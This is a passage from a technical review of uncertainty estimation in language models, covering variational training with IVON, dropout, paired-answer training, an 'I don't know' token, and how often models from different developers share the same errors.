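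The improved Brier score was 0.23. Giving every answer the same 25% chance would have scored better, at 0.19, although choosing that number requires access to difficult questions. Dropout lowered the AUROC in six of the 12 comparisons, and unlearning lowered it in eight. Artificial errors therefore seem to teach a probe to be less confident in general, but do little to help it identify which answers are wrong.

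This problem affects only methods that learn from graded errors. Answer probabilities and semantic entropy don't need this training, and Ahdritz and colleagues' probes need a stronger model instead of graded answers.

### Why models guess anyway

A model can have good information about its uncertainty and still answer when it should abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training makes some false statements unavoidable, even if the training text contains no errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

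Base models make factual errors partly because they are calibrated. A model that hasn't learned someone's birthday minimises its loss by spreading probability over many plausible dates. When it generates text, it produces just one of them, which is almost certainly wrong. The date's low probability accurately reflects the model's ignorance, but the text doesn't show that probability to the reader.

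Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. With one point for a right answer and none for anything else, guessing can only help. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then has the expected score

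p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points.

How often a model guesses depends on the confidence threshold it uses for answering as well as on the quality of its internal signals. For example, a perfectly calibrated model facing 100 questions might have a 90% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, 50% on each of another 30 and 10% on each of the last 30. The table shows how its results change with the threshold. The last column measures guessing as wrong answers' share of wrong answers and abstentions combined.

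| Minimum confidence | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 46 | 0 | 100% |
| 25% | 51 | 19 | 30 | 39% |
| 75% | 36 | 4 | 60 | 6% |

Post-training and instructions can move this threshold without any change to pre-training, so frequent guessing is no evidence that pre-training left a model without a usable signal. Rare guessing is weak evidence of a good signal, because a model can also guess rarely by abstaining on many questions it would have got right. Separating the effects of pre-training from those of later training requires comparing models while holding one stage fixed, as in the comparison of the three versions of Mistral 7B.

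## Single models trained with distributions over weights or with paired answers

Developers could also train a single model differently, so that it represents gaps in what it has learned. Variational learning does this by giving every weight a range of plausible values instead of one number. Pair prediction keeps one number per weight and trains the model on two independent answers to each question.

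### A mean and a variance for every weight

Variational learning represents each weight as a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. Sampling a value for every weight gives a complete model, so one training run can supply any number of models. How much these models disagree can serve as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, as in an ensemble.

Training minimises

λ × (expected loss) + (distance from the prior)

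The expected loss is the average training loss of models drawn from the curves. The prior is a fixed bell curve centred on zero for each weight, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The constant λ is usually the number of training examples. The first term favours narrow curves, because random changes to a well-trained network tend to make it worse. The second term keeps the curves from shrinking to a point. Weights that the data determine precisely end up with narrow curves, while weights that hardly affect the loss keep wider ones.

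For years this worked poorly on large networks, and some researchers suspected that it always would. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, present an optimiser called IVON that made it practical for language models of moderate size. Each training step goes as follows:

1. IVON draws a value for every weight from its curve and runs the network with these values on a batch of text.
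2. It computes the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, as any optimiser does.
3. It multiplies each gradient by the distance between the drawn value and the mean, then divides by the variance. Averaged over many steps, the result is the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the slope changes as the weight moves.
4. It moves each mean downhill, taking smaller steps where the curvature is high.
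5. It sets each standard deviation to 1 / √(λ × (curvature + δ)), where δ is a small constant that comes from the prior.

The third step takes little extra computation because IVON estimates the curvature from a gradient it already computes. Suppose the slope at the mean is g and the curvature is c. At a distance d from the mean, the slope is then about g + cd. Multiplying by d and dividing by the variance gives (gd + cd²) / variance. Over many draws, d averages zero and d² averages the variance, so the whole expression averages c.

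AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, stores two running averages for each weight. IVON also stores two, including one of the curvature, from which it computes the weight's variance. If δ is negligible, a weight with 100 times the curvature of another has one tenth of the standard deviation.

### Language models trained with IVON from scratch

Shen and colleagues pre-trained three models with the GPT-2 architecture on 49.2 billion tokens of web text, each once with AdamW and once with IVON. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average log loss. A perplexity of 13 means the model predicts as well, on average, as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

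| Parameters | Perplexity with AdamW | Perplexity with IVON | Reduction in average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 | 0.011 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 | 0.028 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 | 0.031 |

So variational pre-training didn't make the models worse at prediction, which had been the main worry. The small improvements are less certain, because Shen and colleagues took the AdamW settings from earlier work but searched for good IVON settings on a smaller model. IVON also took 19% to 23% longer to train, at 18.5 hours instead of 15.0 for the smallest model and 44.7 instead of 37.5 for the middle one. They suspect that the sampling step and unoptimised code slowed it down. The extra time is still far less than training a second model would take.

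Sampling takes more compute when the model is in use, because every draw requires a full run of the network. Averaging the predictions of several sampled GPT-2 models lowered perplexity further, but only with more than eight draws.

Shen and colleagues tested uncertainty on image classifiers. They did not test whether sampled GPT-2 models disagree where they are wrong. On a standard set of small images, IVON and dropout both had a calibration error of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for an ensemble of five ordinary networks and 7.4 for AdamW. But the ensemble had a lower log loss than IVON, 0.198 against 0.219, and five separate IVON runs combined had a log loss of 0.179. A single variational run therefore missed some of the benefit of separate runs. One likely reason is that all its samples lie around one solution.

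*Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (Daheim, Meister and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test on language. They used variational learning both to fine-tune models and to train them from scratch, then sampled several models from the learned distribution over weights and generated candidate outputs from each. They selected the candidate most similar, on average, to the others. If the selected candidate still has little in common with the rest, the system can abstain.

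This improved the outputs and reduced hallucinations, and the similarity score was useful for deciding when to abstain. The gains were larger when the sampled models made more diverse predictions. This is evidence that sampled language models provide a usable warning signal, but like semantic entropy, the signal measures total uncertainty. Candidates can differ because the models disagree or because each model spreads its probability across many different outputs.

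Published pre-training runs with IVON don't seem to have grown larger since 2024. In *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction*, Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model on about 50 billion tokens with a modified version of IVON. The modified version made better progress per step, but training took about as long overall. It is therefore unknown whether variational pre-training works for models with many billions of parameters.

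Developers can also use IVON only for fine-tuning. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) uses it to fine-tune models that answer questions about images, which takes 0.8% to 4.2% longer than with AdamW. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) applies IVON to low-rank adapters. The variances then reflect how tightly the fine-tuning data determine the weights. They don't measure how much uncertainty about the weights remained after training on the much larger pre-training corpus. Developers would need a new pre-training run to measure that.

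The amount of disagreement also depends on λ, which researchers can choose. Dividing λ by four doubles every standard deviation. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) deliberately lowers λ to make a language model try more varied answers during reinforcement learning. The disagreement may still rank inputs correctly, but its absolute size means little until someone has compared it with actual errors.

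### Dropout as a cheaper substitute

Gleave and Irving suggested pre-training with dropout, which makes repeated runs of one model give different answers. But dropout makes ordinary pre-training worse.

*One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) reported that dropout hurt a 45-million-parameter language model that saw each piece of text only once. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* found the same for BERT and for Pythia models of 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Higher dropout rates did more harm, and using dropout for only the first 35% of training also hurt. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 all used a dropout rate of 10%, but the developers of newer open models such as LLaMA report no dropout.

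This objection may weaken as developers run short of good text and repeat what they have. Dropout's original purpose was to stop networks from memorising repeated examples, and *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists it among the proposed remedies in language models. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that stronger regularisation, including 10% dropout in some layers, improved a 600-million-parameter model's predictions on unseen text.

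Even without its other drawbacks, dropout might not give good enough uncertainty estimates. *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) compared it with more exact Bayesian methods. Those methods became less certain outside the range of the training data and in gaps within it, but dropout often did not, which is a serious weakness in a method meant to show what a model doesn't know.

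Keeping dropout on while a language model answers can also damage the answers. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026) tested 19 models, ten of which did best with dropout off. At a rate of 60%, accuracy fell by an average of 27 percentage points on memory tasks and one point on reasoning tasks. Lower rates do less damage, and *Distilling What Matters* (2026) found that a rate of 10% in two older models, GPT2-XL and OPT-2.7B, produced some disagreement between runs on all 500 texts. That check shows that the signal isn't constant, but not whether it tracks errors.

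Developers don't need to pre-train with dropout to use it later. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* used dropout when fine-tuning all its BERT models, and those pre-trained without it still did better than those pre-trained with it. Dropout during fine-tuning was also one of the methods that reduced the number of labels needed in Osband and colleagues' BERT experiments. The case for accepting the performance loss from dropout during pre-training is therefore weak.

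### Learning from two answers

Variational learning and dropout both estimate what a model doesn't know from the spread of plausible weights. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) measures this from data instead. It compares the model to a student who may peek at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the subject.

Suppose a model assigns a 50% probability to a coin landing heads. If it does so because the coin is fair, the first toss gives no information about the second, and the probability of two heads is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it does so because the coin is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed, the second toss always matches the first, and the probability of two heads is 0.5. The excess over 0.25 is the epistemic variance, which is the variance of the coin's true chance of heads given the model's information. The table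 adds a third coin, which has either a 70% or a 30% chance of heads.

| What the model knows | Chance of heads | Chance of heads after seeing one head | Chance of two heads | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Its chance of heads is 70% or 30% | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| It is two-headed or two-tailed | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In general, for an answer y,

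epistemic variance = P(y) × (P(y after seeing y) − P(y))

Osband and colleagues used predictions about two labels at once mainly to judge how well a model represents uncertainty, while Johnson and colleagues train on such pairs directly. Each training example has a question and two answers drawn independently from the same source, such as two randomly chosen experts. The model learns to predict the first answer from the question, and the second from the question and the first answer. Training uses the usual log loss, and the architecture of a language model can stay the same. Once trained, the model needs no expert. It scores its own answer twice, once given only the question and once as if an expert had just given that same answer. The difference between the two scores measures how much the model would rely on seeing an expert's answer.

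### Why pairs reveal hidden errors

Ordinary calibration, which Johnson and colleagues call first-order, requires only that predictions match the average true probability among inputs the model treats alike. Second-order calibration also requires the model to correctly estimate how much the true probabilities vary around that average. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model calibrated at predicting pairs of answers is also second-order calibrated. Conversely, every second-order calibrated model corresponds to exactly one calibrated pair model.

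The two answers are independent given the question, so the first would not help a perfect predictor predict the second. If the first answer does improve a calibrated model's prediction of the second, that answer must contain information about the question that the model lacked.

The earlier example of 200 comparisons shows what this adds. The reward model gave the first summary a 60% chance of being preferred every time, but in half the comparisons everybody preferred it, and in the other half only 20% of people did. If two people judge each comparison, both prefer the first summary every time in one half and 4% of the time in the other, or 52% of the time overall. If the true probability were always 60%, the figure would be 36%. The difference is 0.16, and its square root, 0.4, equals the reward model's error of 40 percentage points.

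The variance also limits how often a calibrated model's predictions can be far from the true probability. For example, at least 95% of predictions with an estimated epistemic variance of 0.0005 lie within 10 percentage points of it. This bound requires no assumption about how the answers arise. Real models are not perfectly calibrated, but for yes-or-no questions, Johnson and colleagues show how to correct the bound using a separate set of paired answers.

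All of this applies only to new questions from the same source as the training questions, so it gives no protection on out-of-distribution inputs. The "true" probability is also just how often the experts give an answer. If people consistently prefer summaries that are too long, a pair model will learn that preference and assign no uncertainty to it.

### Tests on images, digits and a frozen lake

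The first experiment used images that more than 50 people had labelled, often inconsistently. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label, so the researchers could compare reported uncertainty with the actual squared error. They also made a harder version with extra classes and scrambled pixels.

| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Reported variance, harder version | Actual squared error, harder version |
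|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Pair prediction | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |

Pair prediction came much closer to the truth than the other methods, and a version with a different network came closer still. The ensemble's eight networks were trained separately, yet their disagreement did not change when the error almost tripled. Separate training did not prevent them from missing the same patterns, which is a concern for Gleave and Irving's proposal. The comparison mainly tests whether the estimates are the right size, so the ensemble might still rank individual images by uncertainty fairly well.

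For a test on text, Johnson and colleagues trained a 19-million-parameter model from scratch to make statements about the digits of π. Asked about a digit, it could truthfully name it, say whether it was even, or spell it out. With so many ways to be right, the low probability of any one sentence says little about whether it is true. They therefore used the ratio

confidence = P(y) / P(y after seeing y)

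If the model is calibrated, the share of its answers that an expert would never give is at most 1 minus its average confidence. For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, its confidence was 0.25 for "that's six" and 0.53 for "that's an even number", which is vaguer and so a safer guess.

The share of false statements was usually slightly below this limit. Filtering by the ratio also let the model give more answers with fewer errors than filtering by probability or by grouping answers with the same meaning. But the ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which can't happen in a calibrated model. In rare cases it reached about 10,000, mostly when the model's own answer was malformed and therefore unlike any first answer in its training data. The researchers now also treat a ratio far above 1 as a warning.

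In the third test, an 85-million-parameter model learned to imitate experts who crossed a frozen lake while avoiding a patch of unsafe ice. The experts always knew where the patch was, but the model could see it only half the time. Plain imitation would lead the model to cross at random when it couldn't see the patch. Filtering by confidence made it go around the lake instead.

### Where the second answer would come from

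A web page almost never contains two independent answers to the same prompt. Short phrases recur, but a language model predicts each token from a long stretch of preceding text, and most of these stretches occur only once. Duplicate pages don't help, because a copied answer is not independent of the original.

In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) use X-rays to explain why single answers cannot replace pairs. They consider scans for which a model gives a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. If one doctor judges each scan, the opinions split evenly whether every scan is ambiguous or half clearly show a need for a cast and half clearly don't. If two doctors judge each scan, they disagree on about half the scans in the first case and none in the second. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) reaches the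 same conclusion for predictions of numbers.

A model can't supply the second answer itself either, because its samples add no information beyond what it has already learned. A larger model could supply as many answers as needed, and Ahdritz and colleagues suggest doing this when training a small model to imitate a large one. The small model would then learn where it falls short of the large one, but developers of the largest models have no larger model to use.

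Pair prediction is therefore more realistic for fine-tuning than for pre-training. Johnson and colleagues expect that collecting paired answers for fine-tuning may be easier than changing a large model's architecture, but they did not try it on a large language model. Human preferences seem a natural place to start, since developers can ask two people to compare the same pair of summaries, though a budget of 100,000 labels would then cover only 50,000 comparisons.

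Ahdritz and colleagues extend the theory from two answers to any number k. The model predicts the whole mixture of true probabilities among inputs it treats alike, rather than only a variance. The approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, but two answers are enough for uncertainty measures based on variance. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) also uses two labels per input, and splits total uncertainty exactly into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

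One of their procedures works on a finished model without further training. It groups the inputs that get the same prediction and uses several labels per input to estimate the mixture within each group. They tested it on images. Text would be harder, because the number of labelled examples required grows with the number of possible answers raised to the power k. Every input in a group also gets the same estimate, so the procedure could show that many of the scans given a 50% prediction are clear cases, but not which ones.

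*Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a weaker standard called epistemic calibration for models that predict a range of probabilities. Whenever such a model predicts a particular range, the average of that range must match the observed frequency. Ordinary single labels are enough to check this, but the check doesn't show whether the width of the range is right.

### A token for "I don't know"

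A model can also learn to report uncertainty from ordinary web text, if it doesn't have to separate the two kinds. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a token with this meaning to the vocabulary of existing models and continued pre-training with a modified loss. When the model's top guess is wrong, the training target moves partly from the correct token to the new one. The share that moves is

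0.5 × (1 − P(correct token) / P(top guess))

Suppose that after "Paris is the capital of", a model gives "Germany" 60% and "France" 15%. The share of the target moved to "I don't know" is 0.5 × (1 − 0.15/0.60) = 0.375, so the target becomes 62.5% "France" and 37.5% "I don't know". When the model's top guess is right, the target stays entirely on the correct word, and a penalty discourages the new "I don't know" token. Without these limits, the model learned to say "I don't know" almost everywhere.

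Cohen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in this way on one billion tokens, very little by pre-training standards. The table compares this training with methods that leave the model unchanged. Precision is the share of attempted answers that were right, and recall is the share of all questions answered correctly.

| Method | TriviaQA precision | TriviaQA recall | PopQA precision | PopQA recall |
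|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0% | 52.0% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Abstain if the first token's probability is low | 70.4% | 41.1% | 64.6% | 20.6% |
| Abstain unless most sampled answers share a meaning | 68.5% | 52.5% | 68.7% | 20.4% |
| "I don't know" token | 72.5% | 52.0% | 78.1% | 20.5% |

The new token gave the highest precision on both sets of questions. But sampling from a model trained on the same text in the usual way would probably have come close, since even sampling from the original model gave almost the same recall with somewhat lower precision. Much of the benefit therefore comes from information the model had already learned in ordinary pre-training. The token's practical advantage is that the model can abstain without first generating many answers.

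The method did not work on the two smallest Pythia models, with 70 and 160 million parameters. Their initial probability for the new token was so low that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss extremely large and training unstable. Training was stable in models with 410 million parameters or more. The method slightly reduced Mistral's summarisation scores.

The loss also doesn't distinguish wrong guesses caused by ignorance from those that are unavoidable. Even a perfect predictor will often guess wrong after "my favourite colour is", and training will push it towards "I don't know" although it has nothing left to learn. Cohen and colleagues suggest applying the loss only to tokens such as names, where a wrong guess more often means a missing fact. In its current form, the token can help a model abstain but would be a poor guide to which labels to collect.

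The token prevents many mistakes but not all. On TriviaQA, the share of questions that Mistral answered wrongly fell from 48% to about 20%. Of 200 remaining wrong answers sampled from several tests, 68.5% matched the original model's. Cohen and colleagues suggest using the loss in pre-training from scratch, where it might affect how a model acquires facts, but they tested it only in further training.

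## Whether models from different developers make independent errors

Developers may not need to pre-train several models themselves. Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and others have each pre-trained language models from scratch, and anyone can download many of these or query them for a fee. These models already provide the ensemble that Gleave and Irving wanted if they disagree where they are wrong, since shared mistakes would make their agreement weak evidence that an answer is correct.

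### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Suppose two models each get 20% of a set of four-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the questions. If their errors are also spread evenly across the three wrong options, they pick the same wrong answer on a third of those questions, or about 1.3% of the full set.

When two real models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer much more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions, and pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On a HuggingFace leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with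 ten options, and the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

Models also tend to fail on the same questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine providers on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. The errors of models from different families had an average correlation of 0.38. If two models have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, then

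share of questions both get wrong = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 20% and ρ = 0.38, both models are wrong on 10.1% of questions, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. If they give the same answer in 60% of those cases, as on Helm, they share a wrong answer on 6% of questions. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two studies.

| | Independent errors | Errors correlated as in the two studies |
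|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 70.1% |
| One right, one wrong | 32% | 19.8% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1.3% | 6.0% |

In the correlated case, about 8% of the answers on which the models agree are wrong, compared with 2% if errors are independent. But the second model still contradicts about 70% of the first model's errors, so disagreement remains a useful warning.

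Disagreement between models is less useful for detecting errors when there are fewer possible answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 open-weight models on true-or-false claims, where two models that are both wrong about a claim always give the same verdict. They trained linear probes to read a verdict from each model's activations. Disagreement between two models' probes revealed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

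### Why the errors coincide

Shared errors have several plausible causes, which researchers have not cleanly separated. All large developers train on much of the same public web, so their models pick up the same misconceptions and lack the same facts. Most of the models are transformers. Developers also tune their models to do well on the same benchmarks, and some train on text that other developers' models wrote. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) adds that training on human feedback may push models towards similar habits.

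Some models may be related in ways nobody has disclosed. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated relationship, and shared web text alone seems unlikely to produce such close agreement.

Some correlation between models' errors comes from randomness in the outcomes rather than shared ignorance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It defines the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. If an event with a true probability of 30% happens, every perfect forecaster has an error of −0.7. Perfect forecasters' errors would therefore be entirely aleatoric and perfectly correlated.

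Mistakes in the answer key could also make models appear to share errors, because two models that both give the right answer would both be scored as wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked this for 15 small models making rough numerical estimates. The models' average errors on each question correlated at about 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the effect of outliers. The study flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the average error by only 5.3%.

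### Whether stronger models are more alike

Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same answer on 60% of the questions both get wrong. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the prediction rises to 74%. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, sharing a company adds 7 points and sharing an architecture adds 8, while the same increase in accuracy adds 5.

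Comparing models of different strength requires some care, because accurate models agree often simply by being right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure that corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

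Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer if each picks an option according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models that are as accurate as these two and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than chance. In the example above, chance agreement is 65.3% and observed agreement is 76.1%, so the similarity is 0.31.

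Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both of their tests. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not explain the trend. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. A preliminary check suggested that using Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, may not be enough to make models more diverse.

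Mistakes in the answer keys could account for part of this trend. As models improve, a growing share of their recorded errors are right answers that the key marks as wrong, and good models will give the same right answers.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) seems to contradict this trend. Among 12 models tested on common sense, the five pairs with the most similar failures all came from a group of weaker open-weight models, while Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. But the paper measured similarity by dividing the number of questions both models failed by the number at least one failed, which does not correct for accuracy. Two independent models that each fail 60% of questions would score about 0.43, while two that each fail 10% would score about 0.05, so the result is weak evidence against the trend.

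### Similar answers to open-ended prompts

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that different models also give similar responses to prompts with no single right answer. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 such prompts, and report detailed results for 25 models. They used embeddings to measure how similar the responses were in meaning, and found an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82 between two different models. For example, most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

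*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that these numbers are less striking than they look. Responses to the same prompt had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas. There was still some convergence, since pairs of responses from the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs that expressed different ideas. In a new test with 15 models, 80.5% of the metaphors about time involved a river.

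This shows that agreement among models can make an open question look as if it had only one good answer. It provides little evidence about shared errors, because a river is not a wrong answer.

### Adding more models

If two models share many errors, a larger group might still help. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent voters:

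effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

The nine models together were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Agreement was still informative, since unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72% for the majority vote overall. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority views.

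Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All the models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), about twice the rate expected from the pairwise correlations. The problems were not multiple choice, so the models may have given different wrong answers, in which case their disagreement would still reveal the errors.

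### Disagreement as an error detector

A developer with only one model can sample it repeatedly, but the model's answers share more errors with each other than with another model's answers. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to graduate-level science questions. In 77% of the sets, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. The practical comparison is therefore between using several models and sampling one model repeatedly.

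*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with equal numbers of samples, using five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. One method drew ten answers from a single model and measured how much their meanings varied. The other drew two answers from each of the five models and measured how much the chosen model's answers differed in meaning from all ten.

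Using several models raised the average AUROC on each of the ten datasets. The gain was largest on questions that require combining several documents (0.15), questions in a conversation (0.14) and translation (0.13). On a test of short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even among the 5% of cases in which a model's own answers varied least, the other models disagreed more with wrong answers than with right ones. Comparing models can therefore catch some of the confident mistakes that repeated sampling misses.

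Using several models helped less with abstaining. When the system declined the 20% of questions with the highest uncertainty, accuracy on the multi-document questions was 69.2% with several models and 66.2% with one. On trivia it was 70.2% with several and 69.0% with one. On a test of common misconceptions, several models did worse than one, at 73.0% compared with 75.0%. Hamidieh and colleagues found that the method works best when right answers are similar and wrong ones vary. It works poorly for summaries, because good summaries of the same text can differ widely.

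A better analysis of one model's samples probably could not match this gain. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) estimated how well errors can be predicted from the similarities among one model's answers by training a neural network to do it. Existing methods already came close to this estimated limit. Adding answers from a second model raised the limit, even when the second model was weaker. To save computation, Xue and colleagues consult the second model only when the first is moderately consistent. Hamidieh and colleagues' results suggest that this skips the cases where a second model is most informative.

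A second model can be used to check an answer without writing one of its own. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) ran the first model's answer through a second model and measured how improbable the words were under the second model. On a broad multiple-choice test, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. But on trivia without a source text, using Llama to check Qwen's answers gave 0.75, lower than the 0.82 from Qwen's own entropy.

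Checking models' answers for contradictions can reveal some errors that comparing the models with each other misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana also asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both claims, both must be wrong about the same one. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written verdicts, depending on the dataset. It can't catch errors by models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

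### What "independent" has to mean

Two models can differ in random seed, training data, architecture or developer without making independent errors. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) reports that the errors of image classifiers became less correlated as their training differed more. Errors were most similar between models that differed only in their random starting weights and least similar between models trained on different datasets.

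Models from different developers do not reliably make independent errors. In Gorbett, Shaham and Jana's main comparison, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the errors of a Gemma model and a large Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes.

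This matters for Gleave and Irving's proposal because models from different developers already differ in seed, and usually in data and training methods too. If their errors still have correlations of about 0.4, models that differ only in seed are unlikely to make more independent errors. Consistent with this, the members of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles all rewarded some of the same flaws. Larger models that differ only in seed may be especially alike. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models with different seeds grew more similar again late in training, while those of smaller models did not.

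The proposal works only if the models' errors are close to independent, and developers can check this only on questions with known answers. Training data seems the most promising thing to vary, since new random seeds leave it unchanged and a new architecture may not be enough. But splitting the available text between models would give each one less to learn from. If this lowered the error correlation from 0.38 to 0.20 but raised each model's error rate from 20% to 25%, both models would still be wrong on 10% of questions.

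## How disagreement changes with model size and shared training

When models make the same mistakes, their disagreement reveals only part of their error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how large that part is for separately pre-trained language models, how it changes with model size, and how much of it remains when models share some of their training. The trend with size matters because most experiments on uncertainty use models far smaller than those developers now release.

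### Visible and invisible error

Even a perfect predictor of text has some average log loss. A calibrated model's loss above that minimum is its epistemic uncertainty.

To find out how much of this loss an ensemble can reveal, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues pool the members' predictions. They average the logarithms of the members' probabilities for each token, then rescale the results so that the pooled probabilities add up to 1. Unless the members all agree, the pooled prediction has a lower loss than the members have on average. The difference is the spread:

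spread = members' average loss − pooled loss

Rearranging this and subtracting the floor from both sides splits the members' error into two parts:

members' average loss − floor = spread + (pooled loss − floor)

Anyone can compute spread from the members' predictions alone, without knowing which tokens came next, because it depends only on how far those predictions are from the pooled one. The predictions alone don't reveal the pooled loss above the floor, which contains all the error that pooling doesn't cancel, including every mistake that the members share.

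Suppose one model gives "Paris" a 50% chance of being the next word and another gives it 70%. Their pooled prediction is about 60%. The table shows the models' error in nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms) for two possible true probabilities.

| True probability of "Paris" | Average loss above the floor | Spread (visible) | Pooled loss above the floor (invisible) |
|---|---|---|---|
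| 60% | 0.021 | 0.021 | Less than 0.001 |
| 90% | 0.242 | 0.021 | 0.221 |

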